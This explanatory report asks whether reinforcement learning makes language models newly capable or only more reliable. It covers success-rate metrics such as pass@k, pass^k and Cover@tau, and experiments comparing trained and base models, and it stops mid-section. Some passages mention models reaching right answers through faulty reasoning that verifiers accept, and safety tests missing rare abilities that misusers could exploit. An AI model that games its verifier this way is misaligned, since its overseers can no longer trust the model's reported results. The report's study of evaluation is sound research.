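# From rare success to reliable performance: does reliability count as a new capability in AI models?

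## The question and the success rates it turns on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text partly by chance, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A description of its abilities therefore has to include how often it succeeds. Developers can sharply raise a model's success rate with training that rewards correct answers. Some researchers think this training gives the model new abilities, while others think it makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

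Suppose a program scrambles a string by cutting it into groups of three characters and moving the first character of each group to the end, so that "abcdef" becomes "bcaefd". A model is asked to write a function that unscrambles the string. Before training, it succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100, and after training it succeeds in 99 out of 100. Does this improvement count as a new capability?

The low figure is realistic. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and estimated its chance of passing this exercise in one attempt at 0.005, or 1 in 200. The same model's chance was 0.9 on an easier exercise, adding one to every number in a list.

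### Why attempts differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer, including whether a function the model writes is correct.

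For a given request, a model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) and most of the technical literature treat it this way. The success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt by a given model at a given task succeeds, which is the combined probability of all correct responses. In the unscrambling example, all the correct functions together have a probability of 1 percent before training and 99 percent after.

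The success rate also depends on settings chosen when the model is run. One is temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At a low temperature the model gives nearly the same answer every time, and its answers vary more as the temperature rises. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred attempts, since variety helps when only one of them has to be right. When the model works as an agent, taking many actions through software tools, the program around it also affects the success rate. A success rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, temperature and set of tools.

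### Verifiers, base models and reinforcement learning

Each attempt needs a verifier, a person or process that decides whether it succeeded. For code, this is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted function on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For mathematics, it may be a proof checker or a comparison with a known answer. For many ordinary tasks, it is a person.

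Verifiers sometimes accept flawed solutions and reject good ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model can reach the right final number in a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, and that this risk grows with the number of attempts. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a model that failed a flight-booking test because it had found a loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution. It also warns that when a leading model fails all of a hundred attempts, this is usually a sign of a broken test.

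Verifier errors matter most when success rates are low. If a verifier accepts 1 in 100 wrong answers, a model that never solves the task will appear to solve it 1 percent of the time. That error rate could not produce a measured success rate of 99 percent. So a claim of rare success requires checking the successful answers more closely than a claim of high success does.

Training that uses a verifier starts from a base model. The term often means a model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In this report it means the model just before the reinforcement learning under discussion, even if that model has already had other training. The distinction matters in practice because Yue and colleagues start from purely pretrained models for mathematics but, following common practice, use models already tuned to follow instructions for programming.

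Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in a loop. The model samples several attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on openly published training methods. By the end of 2025, the researcher Andrej Karpathy was describing RLVR as the major new stage in making language models, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces.

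With rewards of 1 and 0, the training algorithm tries to maximise the model's average single-attempt success rate on the training problems. It learns only from attempts that the model produces. If the model makes eight attempts per round at a problem with a success rate of p = 0.01, a round has about an 8 percent chance of containing a success to reinforce. With p = 0.0001, the chance falls below 0.1 percent, and the model learns nothing from most rounds about how to solve that problem.

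### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

Researchers use three measures based on the success rate, p. The simplest, pass@1, is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. For a single task, it equals p.

The second measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. All k attempts at a task fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

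The third, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For one task

pass^k = p^k.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k because pass@k suits finding a solution, where one good attempt is enough, but a shop or airline needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time. Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. Separate samples from an unchanged model meet these assumptions, but an agent's repeated attempts may not, because the first can change the environment for the second, for example by deleting a file.

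A related figure is the number of attempts needed for a given chance of at least one success. For a 99 percent chance, this is the smallest whole number n for which (1 − p)^n is at most 0.01, or ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) rounded up. The table gives all of these figures for three success rates.

| Success rate p | pass@8 | pass@100 | pass^8 | Attempts for a 99% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
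| 0.01 | 7.7% | 63.4% | 1 in 10^16 | 459 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | over 99.99% | 0.4% | 7 |
| 0.99 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 92.3% | 1 |

At p = 0.01, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, but a run of 100 attempts contains no success more than a third of the time. In the middle row, a model that succeeds half the time scores nearly 100% on pass@8 and nearly 0% on pass^8.

In the example, the measured improvement from training depends on the metric. Pass@1 rose 99-fold, pass^8 rose from practically zero to 92 percent, and pass@100 rose from 63 percent to nearly 100. With 459 attempts allowed, the score would rise only from 99 percent to nearly 100, so someone using that metric might conclude that training had achieved almost nothing.

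Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects to pass@k in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026). He notes that a twenty-sided die with one passing face has a pass@100 of 99.4 percent, even though it fails on 95 percent of its rolls. He accepts the measure for simple tasks where the results can be checked reliably and no person is waiting for them.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, report averages over many tasks, and the same average can describe very different models. Suppose one model solves every task in a benchmark half the time, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. The first has a pass@8 of 99.6 percent and a pass^8 of 0.4 percent, while the second has 50 percent on both. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a large gap between pass@k and pass^k suggests that success depends heavily on chance.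 Many published evaluations report only pass@1, often from a single run, so a reader cannot tell the two models apart.

Nobody observes p directly. Testers run a task n times, count c successes and estimate from there, and for rare successes the estimate is shaky. The obvious method is to put the measured rate c/n into the formula for pass@k, and Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased answer. With a true p of 0.01 and 200 recorded attempts, it reports a pass@100 of about 55 percent on average, where the true value is 63. Their remedy is to ask what share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts contains at least one success:

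1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k in the same manner, as C(c, k) / C(n, k).

No formula can recover a model's true success rate from a test that recorded no successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that zero observed successes do not establish a success rate of zero. In the unscrambling example, a tester who made 100 attempts with the untrained model would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none succeed, and might well record that the model cannot do the task.

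### Two answers

One answer to the opening question is that the model already had the ability and training brought it out. This is usually called elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by prompting, sampling or training. Before any reinforcement, the base model gave 1 percent of its probability to working functions. Training moved probability towards them, which is also called sharpening, and could do so only because the model had already produced some. Anyone with a set of unit tests could have found a working function without training by sampling the base model a few hundred times. Yue and colleagues reason this way. They use pass@k with a large k to find the limits of what a model can solve, and say that they are not measuring practical usefulness.

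The other answer is that reliability does count as a new capability, because it turns an ability nobody could use into one that people can use. Someone who asks the untrained model for the function gets a broken one 99 times out of 100, and without a verifier cannot tell which reply works. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this view in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. They accept that reinforcement learning may add no knowledge, but argue that a model gains something new when it can reliably combine steps it used to get right only some of the time. The argument is strongest for long tasks, where a modest failure rate at each step can make overall success very rare.

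People on both sides accept the same numbers, so part of their disagreement is over words. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, call pass@1 "accuracy" and pass@k "capability". In these terms, a rise from 1 percent to 99 percent is almost by definition a gain in accuracy rather than capability, which will seem strange to a reader who uses "capable" in its everyday sense.

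The elicitation answer needs a limit on k, the number of attempts. A language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts even random typing would produce a correct solution. They therefore rely on what base models do within 128 or 1,024 attempts. The opposing answer has a problem too, because whether anybody could use the untrained model depends on the user's circumstances. A programmer who can make many attempts and check them with automatic tests could use a model that a customer on the phone to an airline could not.

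Experiments can address part of the dispute. The example starts from a 1 percent success rate, but experiments can also test whether training improves performance on tasks that the base model would not solve in thousands of attempts. *From F(x) and G(x) to F(g(x))* frames the question as whether models acquire new skills or activate existing ones, and the main evidence comes from comparing trained models with their base models.

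### What depends on the answer

People who train models want to know where further gains will come from. If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on what the base model can already produce, then the base model's pass@k at some large k roughly limits how far training can go, and a developer who wants more has to improve the base model or find another way to bring in new solutions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* rejects that inference, arguing that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds what the model will do after training.

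People who put models to work mostly care about pass@1 and pass^k. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents for industrial maintenance, uses pass^k on the grounds that repeated tries are impractical in that setting. For these users, the trained model is a different product, regardless of what the base model could do in 459 attempts. But a programmer who can check each attempt with automatic tests may see little more than a saving in time and money.

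Reliability can matter less when a task is dangerous, because a person trying to misuse a model may need only one success, and for some purposes a 1 percent success rate is enough. A safety tester who makes ten attempts at a task with that success rate will see no success about nine times in ten. If the elicitation answer is right, that tester has missed an ability the model already had, and someone else's training run could make it reliable.

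Forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from measurements that each fix a success rate. A common one is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated rate such as 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If recent gains came mostly from models succeeding more often at tasks they had rarely solved, pass@1 would have risen faster than pass@k, and progress might slow once training had worked through the tasks that base models solve occasionally. If reinforcement learning also brings new tasks within reach, this reason to expect a slowdown no longer holds.

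## How often must a model succeed to count as able?

Kim and colleagues use "capability" to mean pass@k, while an airline would want something closer to pass^k before it called a model capable of serving its customers. They differ over how often a model has to succeed before it counts as able. Most uses of the word fit one of three definitions, each of which applies to one model, one task and one verifier:

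- Possible success: the model has the capability if at least one of k attempts succeeds, where k is either a stated number or unlimited.
- Threshold success: the model has the capability if its success rate p is at or above a stated level.
- Graded ability: the model's ability at the task is p itself, and no value of p divides models that can do the task from models that cannot.

### Any success at all

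With unlimited k, possible success requires only that p is above zero. Every language model meets that requirement on every task whose answer it could write down, because of the way it computes probabilities. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores z_1 to z_V for a vocabulary of V tokens, the probability of token i is

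e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_V)).

The number e raised to any finite power is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so that is above zero too. If a correct program or proof is short enough for the model to write, the model has some chance of writing it. (The software that runs a model often discards the least likely tokens before each draw, which does rule many texts out. But this is a setting, and a user who switches it off has not taught the model anything.)

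If a model counts as able whenever it would succeed given unlimited attempts, its chance of success on each attempt can be extremely small. An untrained network that gives the same score to each of 100,000 tokens has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of writing a particular 200-token program, yet this definition counts it as able to write the program, just like the best model in the world. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) proves the matching result for benchmarks. As the number of attempts k grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model's success rate is above zero. If every model has a nonzero success rate on every task, they all approach 100 percent.

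One way to defend the definition is to distinguish the network from the procedure it has learned. Suppose developers train a network to work as a calculator, and a user types "2 + 2 =". Softmax gives "duck" a tiny probability, so a user who asks often enough will eventually get "duck". The learned arithmetic procedure never produces that answer, so the output is a kind of malfunction and not evidence about what the calculator can do.

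A malfunction could also produce a right answer. Suppose someone obtains a proof from the year 3000 that settles P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They force a present-day model to write out the proof, token by token. By the softmax argument, there was a tiny probability that the model would have produced the same text unforced. Few people would conclude that the model can solve P versus NP, since nothing it has learned leads from the question to the proof.

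If this is right, then as k rises, successes at first come from unlikely but coherent lines of reasoning, and past some point further successes come from noise. Up to that point, it would be sensible to define ability as possible success. The point is hard to find because a correct program looks the same however it arose, and researchers cannot read a network's learned procedure well enough to list what it could produce. The point may also move during training, because reinforcement raises the probability of whatever succeeded, so an accidental success in one round can become a regular behavior that later rounds build on.

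### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Luck can account for successes at ordinary values of k when the answers are short. Dragoi and colleagues give an example from OMEGA, a collection of mathematics problems that a program generates. In one set of probability problems, the correct answers in the test take only 30 different values. Their base model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 billion parameters, solves every problem in the set at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 values would solve any given problem within 100 attempts about 97 percent of the time.

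Competition problems have the same weakness. Answers on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and 1,024 blind guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer. A base model's guesses are better than blind, so its pass@1024 on such problems could be high even if its reasoning were never sound.

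Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It is the share of problems on which at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to its answer.

There are too many chains of thought for a person to judge, so Wen and colleagues have another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judge the reasoning in each chain several times. They count a chain as correct under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the judgements to be favourable. They also read the cases where a problem had a small positive pass@K and a CoT-Pass@K of zero themselves, and agreed with the judge that the reasoning contained critical errors.

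Which model scores higher can depend on the measure. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with a version of it that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, pass@K followed the familiar pattern, with the base model catching up with the trained one as K rose and then overtaking it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

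On two easier benchmarks, the base model reached sound solutions given enough attempts. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether it was working these problems out or recalling them from its training data. On a fifth benchmark, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no advantage. The correction therefore matters most for hard, unseen problems with short answers.

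Anticipating the objection about guessing, Yue and colleagues read samples of their base models' reasoning and found at least one sound chain for most of the questions they examined. Many answers to the remaining questions could still be lucky. Reading by hand is more trustworthy than the automatic judge but covers far fewer chains. Wen and colleagues did check some reasoning by hand, but only to find sound work that the judge had wrongly rejected. If the judge sometimes accepts flawed reasoning, the chance that at least one bad chain gets through grows with K, so the scores at K = 1,024 are less trustworthy than those at K = 8.

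Computer programs are much harder to guess than final numbers, because the tests run the code. The unscrambling exercise from the first section is also hard to solve by guessing.

CoT-Pass@K addresses lucky answers, but the softmax argument still applies. A correct chain of thought is also a finite text, so it has a probability above zero, and any model will produce it given unlimited attempts. A claim that a model can succeed is therefore meaningful only if it specifies k, the number of attempts.

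Once k is fixed, possible success behaves like a threshold on p, the model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt. If p equals 1/k and k is large, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is about 63 percent. That chance rises to about 95 percent if p is three times as high and falls to about 10 percent if p is a tenth as high. Testing with k = 1,024 therefore in effect checks whether p is above roughly 0.1 percent. In a wide band around that figure the result depends on luck, so an unchanged model can be judged to have the capability in one test and to lack it in the next.

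### A stated success rate

Threshold success avoids this problem by making the capability depend on p, which stays the same from test to test, rather than on the result of a single test. Choosing the threshold is still difficult. Wang and colleagues set two and give reasons for each.

Wang and colleagues put a task in a model's Null Set if p, the model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt, is below a small number ε. They choose ε with the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If n attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that p is below 3/n. This approximate bound comes from setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, to 5 percent and solving for p. With 128 attempts, 3/n is about 0.023, and they use this as ε.

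A task belongs to the model's Feasible Set if p is at least 0.125. Developers commonly run eight attempts in parallel, and at p = 0.125 one of the eight succeeds on average. Wang and colleagues call tasks with a p between 0.023 and 0.125 Transitional States and leave them out of the rest of their analysis. They argue that a model gains a new capability when a task moves from the Null Set to the Feasible Set.

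The lower line depends on how many attempts the tester chose to make. Wang and colleagues illustrate the Null Set with a task of five steps, each of which the model gets right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, p is 0.3^5, or 0.00243. They say that 128 attempts at such a task produce no success, but a tester would see at least one about 27 percent of the time. The next table shows how this chance changes with the number of attempts, and includes the 1 percent model from the unscrambling example.

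| Attempts n | Null Set line, 3/n | Chance of no success at p = 0.00243 | Chance of no success at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.19 | 96% | 85% |
| 128 | 0.023 | 73% | 28% |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

By the same reasoning, the five-step task would lie well above the line with 10,000 attempts, although the model has not changed. With 16 attempts, the Null Set line would be higher than the Feasible Set line, and a task with a p of 0.15 would fall in both sets.

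Using the rule of three this way also reverses its logic. A run with no successes lets a tester conclude that p is probably small, but a small p does not imply that a run will have no successes. A task with a p of 0.02 is in the Null Set, yet 128 attempts at it will include at least one success 92 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues describe success on a Null Set task as effectively a zero-probability event, which fits a p of one in a billion much better than a p of 0.02.

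The upper line makes practical sense, but only for some users. When p is 0.125, there is about a one-in-three chance that all eight parallel attempts fail. If one succeeds, a user without automatic tests still has to find it among about seven failures. For a user who takes the first answer, the model fails seven times in eight at a task that Wang and colleagues count as feasible.

Any single threshold also ranks improvements oddly. With a threshold of 0.125, a model gains a capability if training raises p from 0.12 to 0.13. It gains none if training raises p from 0.13 to 0.99, although almost everyone would care far more about that change. A 200-fold rise from 0.0001 to 0.02 does not count either. Wang and colleagues want to know whether training on single steps can raise a model above the threshold on tasks of several steps, so they need only a threshold that their trained models clearly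 cross, and its exact position matters little. The position matters a good deal to anyone who wants to count a model's capabilities.

### Every threshold at once

Dragoi and colleagues report results for every threshold instead of choosing one. Their measure, Cover@τ (τ is the Greek letter tau), is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. For example, Cover@0.8 is the share that it gets right in at least 80 percent of attempts. Plotting Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1 gives a curve that never rises as τ increases. Wang and colleagues' two thresholds are two points on this curve. Cover@0.125 is the share of problems in the Feasible Set, and the problems not counted in Cover@0.023 make up the Null Set.

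Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of the curve. For one task, 1 − (1 − p)^k is the area under the function k(1 − τ)^(k−1) between 0 and p. Averaging over all the tasks in a benchmark gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The factor k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is the weight given to each threshold. When k is 1, all thresholds have the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the curve. As k grows, the weight concentrates near zero. For pass@100, more than 99 percent of the weight lies on thresholds below 0.05, so the score is close to the share of problems the model solves at least occasionally. A problem it solves 6 percent of the time adds almost as much to the score as one it solves every time.

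The two models from the first section tie on pass@1 but have different curves. The curve for the model that solves every task half the time stays at 100 percent up to τ = 0.5, then drops to zero. The curve for the model that always solves half the tasks stays at 50 percent at every τ. Only the second model is useful when the requirement is above 0.5, and pass@k would not show this for any choice of k.

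Measurements on real models show similar reversals. Dragoi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several reinforcement learning algorithms and tested the resulting models on mathematics problems that differed from the training problems. The table shows results for the base model and two of the trained versions. GRPO is a standard algorithm for this training, and KL-Cov adds a penalty to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform. All figures are percentages of problems.

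| Model | Integration: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

On the integration problems, GRPO leads on pass@1 and at the 20 percent threshold, but KL-Cov leads by almost eight points at the 80 percent threshold. A developer who chose by pass@1 would pick the one that reliably solves fewer problems.

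In the OMEGA columns, which average five kinds of problem, the base model solves 14.9 percent of the problems at least one time in five, but only 1.1 percent at least four times in five. After GRPO, more than half of the problems that meet the lower standard also meet the higher one. The base model is more consistent on the integration problems, where about 70 percent of those it solves at the lower standard also meet the higher one.

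The two measures conflict most clearly on the OMEGA probability problems, where the test problems again differ from the training ones. With many attempts, the base model beats all the trained versions on pass@k by a wide margin. Its Cover@τ is also strong for τ below 0.01 but has fallen sharply by τ = 0.025, so most of its advantage comes from problems it solves perhaps once or twice in a hundred attempts. Guessing among a few dozen plausible values would succeed about that often. Dragoi and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities are much narrower than its pass@k suggests.

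That conclusion is sound for this kind of problem but may not hold for others. A threshold excludes lucky guesses only if it is higher than the success rate of guessing, so on yes-or-no questions τ must be above 0.5. On programming tasks, guessing almost never works, so a success rate of 1 percent can reflect real but unreliable skill, which a threshold of 0.025 would exclude. Dragoi and colleagues also tested only one small model on a few narrow sets of problems, so their figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of base models in general.

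### What people require of each other

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued about how often someone must succeed to have an ability. In the 1970s the British philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life. Hitting it was clearly possible for him, but Kenny held that he lacks the ability because he cannot do it again when he wants to. Kenny was arguing against the theory that ability is just a kind of possibility. Counting a model as able if it can ever succeed, with no limit on the number of attempts k, applies that theory to machines, so the darts example counts against it too.

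In Kenny's second example, anyone can draw a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack. An ordinary person who tries to draw a red card will succeed half the time, but still lacks the ability to draw one on request. By contrast, a baseball batter who gets a hit in 30 percent of his at-bats is one of the best in the sport. Ability therefore depends on how far the success rate exceeds what luck or an unskilled person would achieve, so no single threshold could work for all tasks.

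Romy Jaster builds on this in *Agents' Abilities*, arguing that a person has an ability when they succeed in a large enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do the thing. The context in which people discuss the ability determines which situations are relevant and what proportion is enough. People in a village pub and at a professional tournament apply different standards to "she can hit the bullseye", and both can be right. On this account, ability is fundamentally a matter of degree, and people apply a threshold when they need a yes-or-no answer.

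The proportion in an account like Jaster's, however, covers more than p does. A person's situations differ in distance, light, noise and tiredness, while p covers only differences in the model's random draws. A model that unscrambles strings 99 percent of the time with one wording of the request may do worse with another, and an account like Jaster's would count the other wordings too.

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply this tradition to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. The word "reliably" makes this a threshold success account. The condition about trying matters especially for base models, which continue text and so, when asked for a function, may write more exercises or imitate a beginner's faulty code.

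Suppose that 90 of the untrained model's 100 replies to the unscrambling exercise are not real attempts. Its one success then comes from 10 real attempts, so it succeeds 10 percent of the time when it tries. Part of the gain from training would then come from getting the model to try at all. For the whole gain to come from this, all or nearly all of the 99 failures would have to be cases of not trying. That is hard to check, since a broken function might be a failed attempt or a faithful imitation of bad code.

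Treating ability as a matter of degree, with no line between able and unable, still requires choosing a scale, and the choice depends on what the success rate is for. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is about 1 percentage point, while a rise from 50 to 99 percent is 49 points. Measured in odds, meaning successes per failure, both are increases of about 100-fold. Someone who can make thousands of attempts and check each one has reason to prefer odds, because the first rise cuts the expected number of attempts needed for a success from 10,000 to 100. Someone who gets only one attempt has reason to prefer percentage points.

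### One percent and ninety-nine percent

Applied to the unscrambling exercise, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Before training (p = 0.01) | After training (p = 0.99) | Is there a new capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible success, unlimited k | Able | Able | No |
| Possible success, k = 459 | Able in 99 tests out of 100 | Able | Almost never |
| Possible success, k = 8 | Able in 8 tests out of 100 | Able | Usually |
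| Threshold success, line at 0.005 | Able | Able | No |
| Threshold success, line at 0.125 | Not able | Able | Yes |
| Graded ability | 0.01 | 0.99 | A large gain in one ability, with no line to cross |

Under possible success, a tester who makes fewer than 69 attempts is more likely than not to record the untrained model as unable, and so to see a new capability after training. Under threshold success, training counts as adding a new capability at any threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.99. The thresholds that Wang and colleagues chose put the exercise in the Null Set before training and in the Feasible Set after it.

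The definitions give different answers in this example because a success rate of 1 percent is close to where people's standards differ. If the untrained model succeeded once in a billion attempts, nobody would see it succeed, and training would have added a capability both by possible success with any practical k and by any sensible threshold. Most of the argument about whether reinforcement learning ever produces such gains starts from Yue and colleagues' pass@k comparison of trained models with their base models.

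## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only frequency

Reinforcement learning can build only on successes that occur during training, so the dispute is over whether practice on problems a model sometimes solves also lets it solve problems it practically never solved before.

### How one success in eight changes a model

Most of the experiments use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It treats the attempts at a problem, commonly eight, as a group and computes an advantage A for each attempt i by comparing its reward r with the others in the group:

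A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38. The algorithm changes the log-probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage, so it pushes the success up seven times as strongly as it pushes each failure down. Because the verifier checks only the result, the update favours the whole successful text, including any false steps. The model's success rate on the problem is then usually a little higher, so later groups contain successes more often, and this feedback can raise the success rate from 1 percent to 99 percent.

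If all eight attempts fail, the average is zero, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures, which is the only case that produces a signal:

1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

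If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure is 7.7 percent at p = 0.01, or about one group in 13. When p is one in a million, it is one group in 125,000. A model that gets each step right half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a twenty-step task. The chance of a mixed group peaks at 99 percent when p is 0.5 and falls back to 7.7 percent when p is 0.99, so the training signal also becomes rarer as a model becomes reliable.

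How much this matters depends on how often training returns to each problem. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a model for 450 steps on 2,000 problems, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each. Each problem therefore came up about 29 times and got about 230 attempts. If p stayed at 0.01, the chance of at least one success in those attempts would be 90 percent. If p stayed at one in a million, the chance would be about 1 in 4,300.

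A model may still learn to solve a problem that gives no training signal at first. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so practice on easier ones can raise its success rate on a harder one until the groups of sampled attempts start to contain successes. Practice can also lower that rate. We can't tell from the algebra which will happen, so researchers have tried to find out by comparing models before and after training.

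### Where the base model overtakes

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues made the best-known comparison, mostly with models that other groups had trained and released. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3.1, all trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They also tested programming models and one model that answers mathematical questions about images. They drew 128 answers per problem on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME and another competition.

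In all three fields, the trained model led when k was 1, but the base model caught up as k reached the tens or hundreds and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B led their base models by nearly 30 points on the AIME at k = 1, but the base models still overtook them as k increased.

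DeepSeek's 2024 report on DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, had already included a similar plot for one model and two benchmarks. DeepSeek's researchers took it to mean that training had made correct answers more common without improving the model's fundamental capabilities.

Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

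For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on its own answers and on the trained model's answers. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, and the researchers concluded that the base model was highly likely to produce such answers itself.

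A sample of two problems is small, and an average over tokens can hide the few tokens that matter. For example, a base model might give 990 tokens of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.95 each, and the ten tokens that the solution depends on a probability of 0.01 each. The solution's perplexity would be 1.10, which is low. But if no other tokens would work in those ten places, the base model has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of choosing all ten. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that the base model would find the solution.

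Yue and colleagues concluded from these results that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model sets an upper bound on the trained one. Training also fell well short of making the base model's occasional successes reliable. After training with any of six algorithms, a model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below its base model's pass@256. By contrast, a model they trained by distillation, meaning on answers written by a stronger model, stayed well above its base model at every k.

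Their own training run, on competition problems from the Omni-MATH set, shows the change step by step. MATH500 is a different, easier benchmark. All figures are percentages of problems.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
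| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the useful gain came in the first 150 steps, with little or no drop in pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new problems of the same kind, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. The model seems to have overfit to the 2,000 training problems, which it had seen many times. Some of the drop in pass@256 may therefore come from training too long on too few problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

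### Easy problems and hard ones

In May 2025, Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and examined which problems produced the pattern. They sampled 256 answers per problem before and after training. In the smaller model, pass@1 on the test problems rose from about 61 to 74 percent, while pass@256 stayed at about 97 percent.

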